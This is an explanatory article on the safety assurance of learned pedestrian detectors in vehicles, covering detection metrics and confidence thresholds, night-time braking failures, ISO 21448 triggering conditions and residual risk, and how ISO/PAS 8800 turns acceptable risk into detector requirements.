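# Safety assurance of learned pedestrian detection in known difficult conditions

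## How a vehicle detects pedestrians, and how detection fails without a fault

Many new cars brake automatically when a pedestrian steps into their path, and automated vehicles have to avoid pedestrians without a driver's help. Both rely on a learned detector, a program trained on labelled sensor data that outputs a box and a confidence value for each object it finds. Engineers know before a car goes on sale that learned detectors miss more people in crowds, darkness, glare and fog than on a clear day. Safety assurance here means using argument and evidence to show that the vehicle is acceptably safe despite these misses, or finding out that it is not.

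In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested a 2023 Honda CR-V with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. In one trial, an adult-sized mannequin dressed in black crossed an unlit road at night as the car approached at 40 km/h on low beams, and the CR-V did not slow down. With high beams it cut its speed by 40%, so its camera, computer and brakes were presumably working and the light made the difference. Across all combinations of clothing and lighting, the CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of trials and a Subaru Forester hit it in 2%, so the task is possible for a production car.

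Kidd and Spivey measured speed, which does not by itself show at what stage the system lost the pedestrian. They suggest that the hardware may be insufficient or the detection algorithms too brittle. If the detector was the cause, every component worked as built, but the detector produced no usable bounding box around the pedestrian.

### From sensor to brake

Carmakers rarely publish how their systems work, so an open system is a useful example. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator and whose code and safety case are public. A radar first picks up an object ahead and measures its relative speed. A small program then computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep the same speed and direction. If the result is under four seconds (about 44 metres at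 40 km/h, for a person standing still), SMIRK passes the latest camera image to the detector, a neural network of a widely used type called YOLO.

The detector receives only that image. If it reports a pedestrian, the image goes to an anomaly detector, a network that rejects images unlike the training data, and then through common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly. The brake program receives a signal only after these checks, and it always brakes at full force. Because the checks run only when the detector reports a pedestrian, they can discard a correct detection but cannot recover a missed pedestrian.

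An automated vehicle needs a longer chain because it has to steer around people and anticipate their movements as well as stop. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues describe the usual stages as perception and localisation, path planning, behaviour selection, and motion control. Perception includes both detection and tracking. Tracking links the boxes from successive images into one person's path and estimates that person's speed and direction. The planner works from these estimates, not from the image. Some developers use a single network that maps sensor data directly to driving commands, but Si and colleagues exclude that design because measurable safety criteria are much harder to formulate for it.

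Tracking can bridge a short gap in detection. Si and colleagues calculate that if the system accepts a pedestrian who is detected in at least two of three images, a detector that is right 90.2% of the time on one image would be right 97.3% of the time. The calculation is correct, but it holds only if the three images are independent, and on a dark road they are not. The same coat under the same headlights produces nearly the same image a tenth of a second later, so whatever made the detector miss the person in the first image will probably still be there in the third.

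### Hits, misses and the confidence threshold

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with labelled boxes that mark where the pedestrians are. They measure agreement by the overlap, also called intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

overlap = area(detected ∩ labelled) / area(detected ∪ labelled)

If the labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detected box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right, the two share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. If the detected box is 20 pixels to the right instead, the overlap drops to 0.33.

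Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, use a common way of counting. They go through the boxes from the highest confidence to the lowest and match each to the labelled pedestrian it overlaps most. An overlap of at least 0.5 makes a hit. A box that overlaps nobody well enough is a false alarm, and so is a spare box on a person who already has one. A miss is a labelled pedestrian who ends up with no matching box. Two ratios follow from the counts:

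recall = hits / (hits + misses)

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Recall is the share of the people present that the detector found, and the miss rate is the share it missed. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that were correct. Testers often report false alarms per image instead of a false positive rate, because that rate would require counting the places where the detector correctly reported nothing, and an image has no definite number of them.

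These counts are based on boxes, which only approximate the information the car needs. Borg and colleagues show a detection that was counted as a false alarm, with an overlap of 0.3, although it lay on a real pedestrian. The labelled box extended far down to include what was probably a single pixel of the person. If that pedestrian had been on a collision course, braking would have been correct.

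The confidence value runs from 0 to 1. Si and colleagues warn that it reflects how well the image fits what the network learned and need not match the real probability of being right, so 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance. Developers must still choose a confidence threshold after training, and the system discards every box below it.

In an invented example, a few night images contain ten labelled pedestrians. The detector puts matching boxes on nine of them, with confidences of 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.72, 0.55, 0.42, 0.36 and 0.27. It also puts boxes on a bollard (0.61), a poster (0.38), a shrub (0.33) and a reflection (0.29).

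| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 60% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 90% | 69% |

The detector is the same in every row. A developer who lowers the threshold from 0.70 to 0.25 finds four more people but also gets four false detections for which the car might brake. The detector produces no box for the tenth pedestrian, so no threshold will recover that person. This matters because *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sets the safety aim of a threshold at which the detector misses no safety-critical pedestrian. How far real detectors can meet that aim remains open.

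Raising the threshold increases the miss rate much more for some detectors than for others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, missed 18.9% at a threshold of 0.25, 27.5% at 0.50 and 51.3% at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN, which its developers had trained for pedestrians, missed only 5.6% at 0.25 and 10.8% at 0.75. A buyer or regulator can therefore learn little from a miss rate quoted without its threshold. The comparison does not report how many false alarms each detector raised at these thresholds.

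*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports how many false alarms result from lowering the detection threshold to reduce misses at night. A threshold set on clear daytime images to keep misses within 20% missed 28–36% of objects at night. Lowering it for night images brought misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which no car could act on. Across the conditions tested, 11–18% of objects had no matching box even with the threshold at 0.001. These figures cover vehicles and cyclists as well as pedestrians. The detector had also learned from general photographs, so one trained on night driving should do better. Still, darkness made the whole trade-off between misses and false alarms worse, and moving the threshold could only reduce one by increasing the other.

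SMIRK shows the same trade-off with a different control. Borg and colleagues chose their threshold, 0.448, to limit false alarms to one per thousand images. On new test images, the pedestrian detector alone exceeded that limit, and adding the anomaly detector brought the rate back under it. For pedestrians within 80 metres in the final verification data, the added check cut false alarms from 330 to 23. It also raised misses about fourteenfold, from 210 to 2,972 of roughly 152,000 pedestrians, though the resulting miss rate of about 2% still met the team's requirements.

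Researchers disagree somewhat about which error deserves more weight. Si and colleagues connect recall with the safety of pedestrians and precision mainly with the comfort of passengers. Borg and colleagues rate needless emergency braking as a hazard that can kill. Their view seems right for a system that always brakes at full force, since a driver following close behind gets no warning.

### Who supervises, and where the system may operate

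In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues judge a missed pedestrian to be more severe than sudden needless braking but also more controllable, because the driver can still brake. The driver can do almost nothing about needless braking. This may explain why they set the threshold from a limit on false alarms. The argument is reasonable for SMIRK, but it fails if nobody is watching the road.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) distinguishes six levels of driving automation, which it adopted from the engineering society SAE. At Level 0, the driver does everything. At Levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance in the broad sense, the system controls speed, steering or both, but a person must watch the road throughout and respond to what happens. From Level 3 up, the system monitors the road. A Level 3 vehicle may still hand the task back to a user who is ready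 to take over, while a Level 4 or 5 vehicle must handle its own limits. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the driver of an assisted car may therefore still notice the pedestrian and respond, but in a Level 4 vehicle only another sensor or another part of the system can catch the miss.

How good that second chance is depends on the driver. ISO treats falling asleep behind a hands-free Level 2 system as foreseeable misuse, which the manufacturer has to consider, and notes that misuse can come from overconfidence in the system. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving is "an advanced driver assistance system" that relies exclusively on cameras, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in a passage quoted in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026 NHTSA stepped up its inquiry into how the system handles glare, fog and dust. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up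 Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system gave no warning of impaired cameras until immediately before impact. Drivers are supposed to watch the road the whole time, but one who has come to rely on the warning has very little time to react.

A developer can also limit the conditions in which a driving function is designed to operate, such as road type, speed, weather and light. These conditions are the function's operational design domain (ODD). Only Level 5 has no such limit. SMIRK has an extremely narrow ODD: clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a single-lane rural road, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. Its good figures all come from those conditions, so they are not evidence of how well pedestrians can be detected on the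 Honda's dark road.

Excluding night from the ODD would make the safety argument for a detector much easier, but it would also leave out much of the harm the detector is meant to prevent. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, from the US insurers' road safety institute (IIHS), notes that most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. An exclusion in the user manual also does not by itself stop anyone from switching the function on after sunset.

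### Malfunction and insufficiency

A car may drive on towards a pedestrian because a loose connector has cut off the camera, or because the detector, working as built, finds no pedestrian in a dark but faultless image. ISO 26262, the established standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, covers the first case. It concerns hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, where a part departs from its intended function because of a hardware failure or a design error. It does not cover the second case because, as ISO puts it, the standard "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". ISO concedes that one could call the weak detector a systematic fault, but the remedies differ: there is no broken part to replace, so the developer has to improve the sensing, restrict the function or test it in far more situations. ISO wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for functional insufficiencies, which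 are weaknesses in the specification or performance of a system that works as built. ISO names machine learning as an area where the problem is especially relevant. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists some of the reasons, including incomplete training data and unpredictable reactions to new events. In the terms of ISO 21448, the darkness is a triggering condition, a specific condition of the scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour.

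Si and colleagues, working from a preliminary 2019 edition of ISO 21448, objected that the standard dealt mainly with driver assistance and could not cover vehicles that must keep themselves safe. The 2022 edition extended the scope to all levels of driving automation. That edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is still current, though ISO has marked it for revision in its catalogue since October 2025.

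## Triggering conditions and residual risk in ISO 21448

Darkness harms a pedestrian only in combination with other factors. On the unlit road where the Honda CR-V failed to slow down, the car also had to be poor at detecting people in the dark, it had to keep driving, and someone (a mannequin in the trial) had to be in its way. ISO 21448 has a separate term for each of these elements, so that engineers can say which they intend to change.

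Under ISO 21448, a condition is only a *potential* triggering condition until someone has shown that it can set off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Whether darkness is a triggering condition therefore depends on the car. In Kidd and Spivey's night trials, it clearly was one for the Honda but hardly one for the Subaru.

A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in either the specification or the performance. For example, the specification is incomplete if it doesn't require detecting dark-clothed people on unlit roads, and the performance is insufficient if the camera or the detector cannot meet that requirement. The two are hard to distinguish for a learned detector, because nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like and the training images partly replace a specification. A training set with few night scenes could therefore count as either kind of insufficiency.

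An insufficiency in one element, such as the detector, first produces what ISO 21448 calls an output insufficiency, in this case a missing bounding box. The element's insufficiency is single-point if it can cause hazardous behaviour on its own, and multiple-point if another element must also fall short. Adding a second sensor does not automatically make an insufficiency multiple-point. SMIRK, for example, brakes only if both its radar and its camera detect the pedestrian, so a miss by either one prevents braking.

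| Term | Meaning | On the unlit road |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The condition of the scenario that sets off the system's reaction | Darkness, with dark clothing and low beams |
| Functional insufficiency | The weakness that this condition activates | The detector cannot pick out a dark figure |
| Output insufficiency | The resulting flaw in what one element passes on | No box around the pedestrian |
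| Hazardous behaviour | What the vehicle then does | It drives on without braking |
| Hazard | The potential source of harm caused by that behaviour | A moving car that does not stop for people |
| Hazardous event | The hazard in a scenario where it can lead to harm | Someone is crossing ahead |
| Harm | The injury, if nobody gains control of the event in time | The car hits the person |

The table paraphrases "hazardous behaviour" because ISO 21448 uses the term throughout without defining it. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) noted this gap in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, a German study of how to find triggering conditions. (SOTIF stands for safety of the intended functionality.) They define hazardous behaviour as a concrete action of the vehicle that unfolds over time, is visible from outside as movement, and brings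 about at least one hazard. By this definition, a missing bounding box is not hazardous behaviour, so the number of hazardous behaviours cannot be determined from the number of misses.

The causal chain in ISO 21448 fits needless braking better than it fits a missed pedestrian. Graubohm and colleagues observe that ISO's model includes the people at risk only from the hazardous event onward. Braking hard for a shadow is hazardous behaviour even on an empty road, and it leads to a hazardous event when another car is close behind. When the car misses a pedestrian, however, driving on at 40 km/h is hazardous only because the pedestrian is there. Graubohm and colleagues' example of a hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, also includes the person at risk before the hazardous event.

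ISO's definition of a triggering condition also covers conditions that leave the system unable to prevent or detect foreseeable misuse. In ISO's example of a Level 2 motorway assistant with a driver-monitoring camera, harm requires an inattentive driver, a condition that makes the car steer wrongly, and another that prevents the camera from detecting the inattention. The two conditions can have the same cause. For example, low sun could dazzle the front camera and also lead the driver to put on sunglasses, which hide their eyes from the driver-monitoring camera.

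### How much risk may remain

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to "valid societal moral concepts", which leaves much to judgement. The acceptance criterion puts that judgement in a form engineers can apply. It may be a number, such as a maximum rate of incidents per hour, or a principle, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

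An acceptance criterion describes the risk on the road, which nobody can measure before the car is on sale. Manufacturers therefore also need a validation target, a value they can reach in testing to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion. ISO gives the examples of one accident per X kilometres for a criterion and no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of Y hours for a target, without specifying X or Y. Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after all safety measures have been taken, and the manufacturer has to compare it with the criterion.

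A single criterion for all driving can hide a high accident rate at night. If a car covers a tenth of its distance in the dark and causes no accidents by day, it could have ten times the permitted accident rate at night and still meet the criterion. ISO notes that validation targets depend on the market and the operational scenarios, and that one criterion may need several targets. A manufacturer can therefore set a separate target for unlit roads, but the definitions do not require this.

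### Known and unknown scenarios

A scenario in ISO 21448 is a sequence of scenes over a period of time, including what the people and vehicles in it do. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, explain how developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them. A pedestrian in daylight whom the car reliably detects belongs to a known scenario that is not hazardous. A dark-clothed pedestrian on an unlit road belongs to a known hazardous scenario, a category that the 2021 ISO draft called Area 2. Area 3 holds the hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet. Unknown scenarios that the car would handle well need no action. Developers aim to shrink Areas 2 and 3. When a test driver discovers a new problem, the scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, but the car is no safer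 until the developers address it.

*PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025) recounts the standard's example of an unknown hazardous scenario, in which detection algorithms ignore a person on a skateboard, who moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. The speed would be the triggering condition, and the narrow range of speeds in the data would explain the insufficiency. However, a detector that processes one image at a time, as SMIRK's does, cannot measure speed. In such a system, speed could matter only at a later stage, for instance if the tracker discarded boxes that moved too fast for someone on foot. If the detector missed the skateboarder, the unusual posture would be a more likely cause. Engineers would have to find out which element failed before choosing a remedy, because more images of skateboarders would not fix a tracker that discards fast-moving boxes.

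The example also shows that whether a scenario is "unknown" depends on the developer and the date. Any manufacturer that has read the standard knows about the skateboarder. But a manufacturer that has listed darkness as a triggering condition does not know every hazardous scenario in the dark. For example, the US insurers' institute reported that high-visibility clothing may thwart a car's sensors, which few engineers would have guessed.

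### Darkness from first analysis to the road

Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer whose emergency braking has the same weakness as the Honda's would work through a loop that begins with a specification of the function, its ODD and its known limits. ISO describes the standard as an argument framework with guidance, so at most steps the standard sets a task and the manufacturer decides what counts as doing it well enough.

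The next task is to identify the hazards, such as failing to brake for a person or braking for no reason, and evaluate their risk. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the residual risk whenever severity and controllability are both rated above zero, meaning that somebody could be hurt and drivers cannot always be expected to prevent it. How often the situation arises does not matter at this stage, so the manufacturer cannot leave darkness out of the analysis just because few of its customers use unlit roads.

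The manufacturer must then specify an acceptance criterion, and it has the most freedom in this step. Abbaspour and colleagues mention one undesired event per million kilometres as an example, without deriving it. They also list principles from which a manufacturer may start, and these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. One principle is that the benefits should outweigh any new risk. A system that fails to brake in most night trials could satisfy it, provided that needless braking is rare and drivers do not become careless, because a car without the system would never brake by itself. Another principle is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. The same system looks poor by that standard, since the Subaru, a production car, does much better.

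The manufacturer now looks for the insufficiencies behind the misses. Kidd and Spivey could not separate hardware from algorithms by watching the car from outside, but a manufacturer can compare the stored images with the detector's bounding boxes. If a person can see the pedestrian in the image, the detector is the likely weak point. If nobody can, the cause comes before the detector, perhaps in the headlights or the camera. ISO also mentions the optical properties of the windscreen.

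Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer then estimates whether the system's response to each triggering condition is acceptable. With high beams, the Honda brakes partially but the impact still occurs at 24 km/h, with a little over a third of the original kinetic energy. It is up to the manufacturer to argue whether this response is acceptable or only an improvement.

If the response is not acceptable, the manufacturer must modify the function. ISO groups the measures into changes to the system, restrictions of the function, handing over authority, and steps against misuse. For darkness, a change could mean better headlights, an infrared camera or more night images in the training data. A restriction could be a lower maximum speed on unlit roads, at least for a self-driving vehicle. Handing over authority is of little use for emergency braking, because the driver is already driving.

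A modification that remedies one condition may create a weakness in another. Conrad and Schildbach analysed a trajectory planner, the software that computes the path a car should follow, and found that its interaction with the steering control could make the car oscillate. They proposed leaving the first part of each planned path unchanged. This adds 200 milliseconds to the reaction time, which they judged acceptable because human drivers take longer to react. The example helps to explain why, under ISO 21448, the developer returns to the specification after a modification.

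The manufacturer next tests the system, starting with known scenarios. ISO lists separate checks of the sensing, the planning and the actuation before a check of the integrated system. Running the detector on labelled night images checks only the sensing, so a good result there cannot replace a test of the whole system, such as driving at a mannequin on a dark test track. The manufacturer then evaluates the residual risk from the known hazardous scenarios. How many images or kilometres are enough is a statistical question, and the standard's definitions do not set a fixed number. For unknown scenarios, the manufacturer has to search more broadly, for instance with long-term driving on public roads. No such search can prove that Area 3 is empty, so this evaluation also ends in an estimate of residual risk.

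The results of both evaluations go into a recommendation on release. The 2021 ISO draft included a worked example of setting and validating an acceptable rate of needless activations for emergency braking systems. A manufacturer could use the same method for pedestrians missed in the dark, but would have to find its own figures.

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added an operation phase, in which the manufacturer has to observe the system in use after release. If field reports show that the car misses pedestrians under a type of street lamp that no one tested, the manufacturer has to evaluate and resolve the problem. Engineers knew about darkness from the start, so waiting for such reports is a poor way to learn how the system performs in it.

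### How engineers find triggering conditions

The most direct way to identify triggering conditions is to start from a list. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, applied this method to the emergency braking of a driverless test robot, which detects obstacles with lidar (laser sensors that measure distance). They built a database of conditions from the catalogue in an annex of ISO 21448 and a British standard. The database branches from broad categories, such as environmental conditions, down to specific ones, such as light, medium and heavy snow. They began with a simple scenario in which the robot drives towards a fixed object on a dry road in clear weather. They then added one condition at a time and assessed with domain experts whether it would affect the sensors, the perception algorithms,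 the decision or the brakes.

The conditions on the list cause danger in different ways. Heavy snow may shorten the lidar's range so much that the robot detects an object too late. Dense fog may be detected as an object and cause needless braking. Heavy rain can be dangerous even if perception works perfectly, because the robot needs longer to stop. The formula for safe distance gives about 40 metres at 50 km/h, assuming the robot brakes at 5 m/s². If a wet road allowed only 3 m/s² (an invented figure), it would give 57 metres. A list is easy to use and hard to dispute, but it contains only the conditions somebody has already added. Adding them one at a time also misses combinations such as rain at night.

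Conrad and Schildbach applied several of the methods that ISO recommends to their planner and identified 40 potential triggering conditions and 14 insufficiencies. When they planned simulations with extreme values of speed, wind, friction and load, there were too many combinations to run, so they kept only pairs of extremes. They could not say whether many of the conditions they took from the literature would affect the planner or some other part of the car.

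System-theoretic process analysis works backwards from the harm. Engineers draw the vehicle as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, then ask what would happen if each command were absent, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Graubohm and colleagues applied this method to a Level 4 vehicle that comes too close to a pedestrian. They considered two hazardous behaviours, failing to brake to a standstill and swerving out of the lane towards the person. From these they derived 12 unsafe commands and 103 scenarios that end in a loss. They discarded 48 scenarios, mainly because the cause was a fault, such as a broken control unit, which ISO 26262 covers. They linked the other 55 to 18 triggering conditions. In one example, a low sun blinds the sensors, the perception system passes on wrong information, and the car reacts too late to a person in its path.

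Some of the 18 conditions were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios to as many as 14 conditions. The conditions linked to the most scenarios deserve attention first. Critics have called the method unstructured brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues disagree because each step directs the analyst to specific causes, but they concede a serious weakness. If the analyst overlooks a hazardous behaviour at the start, the analysis also misses every scenario that would have followed from it. They also leave open whether anyone can check how thorough such an analysis was.

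Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, used recorded data to direct the experts' attention. They worked with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. In the experts' first version, a missed object depended on how far other things hid it, whether it was cut off at the edge of the view, and reflections. Weather, road surface and light were further back in the chain. The researchers filled in the tables by counting in 80% of the lidar data:

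probability of a miss in given circumstances = misses in those circumstances / all objects in those circumstances

They used the remaining 20% to look for scenes that the network explained badly. As an invented example, suppose the network had learned from 1,000 clearly visible objects, of which the detector missed 20. Missing another such object would then be a rare outcome at the 5% level. In a new scene with 20 such objects, chance alone would give a rarity score of about 1 (5% of 20). If the detector missed four of them, the score would be about 4.5, and the scene would go to the experts.

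On average, the method selected fewer than 4% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. The experts found no explanation for 29 of the scenes with unexpected misses and proposed at least one for 33 others. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, and label errors eight times. Label errors are worth finding but are not conditions of the scenario. The researchers then added traffic density to the network as a cause of misses and repeated the test. The number of badly explained scenes fell by about 25%, and the experts accepted density as a new triggering condition. The number rose by 29% when the researchers added whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving, so adding a variable does not always improve the result.

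The method can find conditions that nobody had listed, which the other two methods do not do reliably. Experts must still recognise each condition and someone must label it, and Adee and colleagues had no labels for several of the proposed conditions, such as cars loaded on a trailer. They warn that density may be a proxy for a third variable and that they cannot show that the final network is complete. The data also came almost entirely from motorways (199,645 data points, against 863 from urban roads), so the finding provides little evidence about pedestrians.

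### Crowds, curves and roads outside the ODD

ISO's definition does not require a triggering condition to be rare or adverse. Dense traffic can be one, although it is part of ordinary driving, and so can a crowd at a city crossing. If the crowd makes the detector miss people and the car then fails to brake for them, the crowd is a triggering condition. How common the condition is does affect the choice of remedy. An operator of driverless taxis can suspend the service in fog, but an ODD without crowds would exclude much of the city centre.

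It is less clear whether the triggering condition is the crowd itself or the occlusion of people within it. In the network of Adee and colleagues, density helped to explain misses even with occlusion included. Either density matters in some other way, or the occlusion labels were too coarse. Recording both seems sensible, since occlusion describes what is difficult for the detector and the crowd describes where the car will encounter it. The engineer must also decide how many people make a crowd. Adee and colleagues used four levels of density, from low to very high, but another team could define them differently.

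Conrad and Schildbach describe a car that keeps its distance using a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The system works as intended on a straight road, but on a bend it detects a slower car ahead in the same lane too late to brake and prevent a collision. Neither the bend nor the slower car would cause the collision alone, so the triggering condition is the combination of the two. "Darkness" is often shorthand for a similar combination. The Honda's response changed when the testers switched from low to high beams, although the night was just as dark, so a test report that lists only "night" may omit a relevant condition such as the headlight setting.

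Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer cannot avoid analysing night driving by excluding night from the ODD. The standard classifies activating a system outside the ODD given in the user manual as direct misuse, and hence as a potential triggering condition, whether or not the car can prevent it. The manufacturer has to consider such misuse where it is reasonably foreseeable, and driving after sunset surely is. Only deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use are outside the standard. This rule is hard to apply to emergency braking, which is usually on by default, so the driver does not activate it. It can also get dark during a journey, in which case the car itself would have to detect that it has left its ODD.

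### Components rated as not safety-relevant

A car can also misjudge whether it is inside its ODD, and Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, use such a case to criticize current practice. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by severity (S0 to S3), exposure, meaning how often the situation arises (E1 to E4), and controllability (C0 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). The combination determines an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Low combinations instead receive the label QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality procedures are enough. Abbaspour and colleagues object that companies then treat a QM component as entirely irrelevant to safety and never examine it for functional insufficiencies.

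Their example is a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road next to a motorway, wrongly locates itself on the motorway and offers the function. The driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something. They rate the hazard S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. In their table, an exposure rating one step higher would have given ASIL A. People could be severely injured even though every component works as built.

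In the same table, a failure that may kill a pedestrian (S3) is still rated QM if the situation is very rare (E1) and drivers can normally cope with it (C2). Darkness is too common to be rated E1, but dense fog in a dry region might be.

ISO 21448 itself answers much of this objection. Its test for whether a residual-risk assessment is needed ignores exposure, so the hands-off example requires one despite its QM rating, as Abbaspour and colleagues point out. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues likewise state that the integrity level plays no role in this analysis. The objection is therefore to misreadings of the standards. Abbaspour and colleagues give no figures on how common the misreading is, and in their example they assume that the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. The example shows that a QM component can need the analysis, which is enough for their point, but it does not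 show that the analysis would find an unacceptable risk.

They go further and demand a full analysis of every AI perception component and, where this finds a hazard, the use of the AI-specific specification ISO/PAS 8800. This could be a lot of work for hazards that almost never arise. The manufacturer can still take rarity into account later, but it must estimate how often harm would occur and compare the result with the criterion before it can set the hazard aside.

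Abbaspour and colleagues are not quite consistent about the test. In places they write that severity *or* controllability above zero is enough, but their worked example requires both. Requiring both makes more sense, since an event that cannot hurt anyone needs no limit on its frequency. But it leaves a loophole that their objection does not address. A manufacturer of a driver-assistance system could rate a missed pedestrian as C0, controllable in general, on the grounds that the driver is watching the road, and then never assess the residual risk, however often the detector missed people in the dark. The Tesla drivers whose system gave no warning until just before impact are a reason to distrust that rating.

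## Turning acceptable risk into a requirement on the detector

An acceptance criterion limits harm on the road, but a detector only puts boxes on images, so the engineers who train it cannot use the criterion directly. They need a performance target, which limits the errors of one system element, such as the share of pedestrians the detector may miss. Deriving the target from the criterion takes several steps, each depending on assumptions about the road, the car and the people in front of it.

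### A pedestrian between parked cars

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, work through the first steps of this process for an automated car on a straight city street lined with parked cars, where a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The analysis starts from society's expectations that the car obey traffic law and pose less risk overall than human drivers do in a comparable operational design domain (ODD). The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane at a speed that leaves too little time to brake.

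The car behaves this way because it cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. Nolte and colleagues trace this weakness to the specification, which did not mention that the ODD contains occluded areas where people may be standing. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. To reduce the risk, the developer has to include occluded areas in the car's model of its surroundings and specify how the car should respond to people who may emerge from them. If the car's perception is learned, the training set must therefore contain labelled occluded areas.

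A pedestrian detector reports only the people in the image, but the car also needs information about the areas it cannot see. A better detector would therefore not meet this requirement, however few people it missed.

Nolte and colleagues set no numerical target in their example. They leave out the risk assessment because they only want to show how the analyses connect. Their safety goal would not produce a target anyway, because it permits no collisions, which no detector can guarantee. The demand for less risk than human drivers pose is more useful, because researchers can estimate how often human drivers hit people on such streets.

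Suppose, using invented figures, that the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead and the car can brake at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h the car needs 12 metres to stop, which leaves 3 metres, or 0.2 seconds, to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes. At 30 km/h it needs just over 4 metres to stop, which leaves 1.3 seconds. A camera that takes ten images per second delivers two images in the first case and about twelve in the second. The detector's task therefore depends heavily on how fast the planner lets the car drive past parked cars, and a developer who sets the detector's target without settling the speed may set one that no detector can meet.

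The developer also has to work out how often the car may fail in such encounters:

permitted share of failures = permitted injuries per km / (encounters per km × share of failures that injure someone)

If the criterion permits one such injury in 10 million kilometres, a pedestrian steps out like this once every 10,000 kilometres, and half of the failures injure someone, the car must fail in no more than 0.2% of these encounters.

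The last step, from encounters to images, is the most uncertain. This example assumes that the car drives at 30 km/h and that one detection in the twelve images is enough. If misses were independent, the detector could miss the pedestrian in 59% of images and still meet the acceptance criterion, failing in fewer than 0.2% of encounters. But if a pedestrian who is missed once stays undetected throughout, the detector can miss the pedestrian in only 0.2% of images. Real detectors lie between these extremes, so the limit for a given detector can only be determined from recorded sequences.

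### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In December 2024 ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually called ISO/PAS 8800, which covers learned components and other AI in road vehicles. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. It also applies to AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

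ISO/PAS 8800 gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project, but does not set a permitted miss rate. According to ISO, applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast to specify in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptably low. The document leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for the British standards body BSI, paraphrases many of the requirements. The developer must first define the input space, meaning everything the component may receive as input. Hawkins describes it by its content, such as roads, weather and objects, and by its form, such as image size and resolution. If the ODD includes unlit roads, the input space would therefore include dark images, and the developer would have to describe what the camera delivers on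 those roads.

Every safety requirement on the learned component must be traceable to a system safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario, a possible cause of a functional insufficiency, or a triggering condition. The requirement to label occluded areas, for example, traces back to the hidden pedestrian. The developer must also analyse the data sets for gaps that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, and specify how to prevent or mitigate them. If the training set has few night images, the developer must address the shortage as well as note it as a limitation. Each component test needs a pass/fail criterion.

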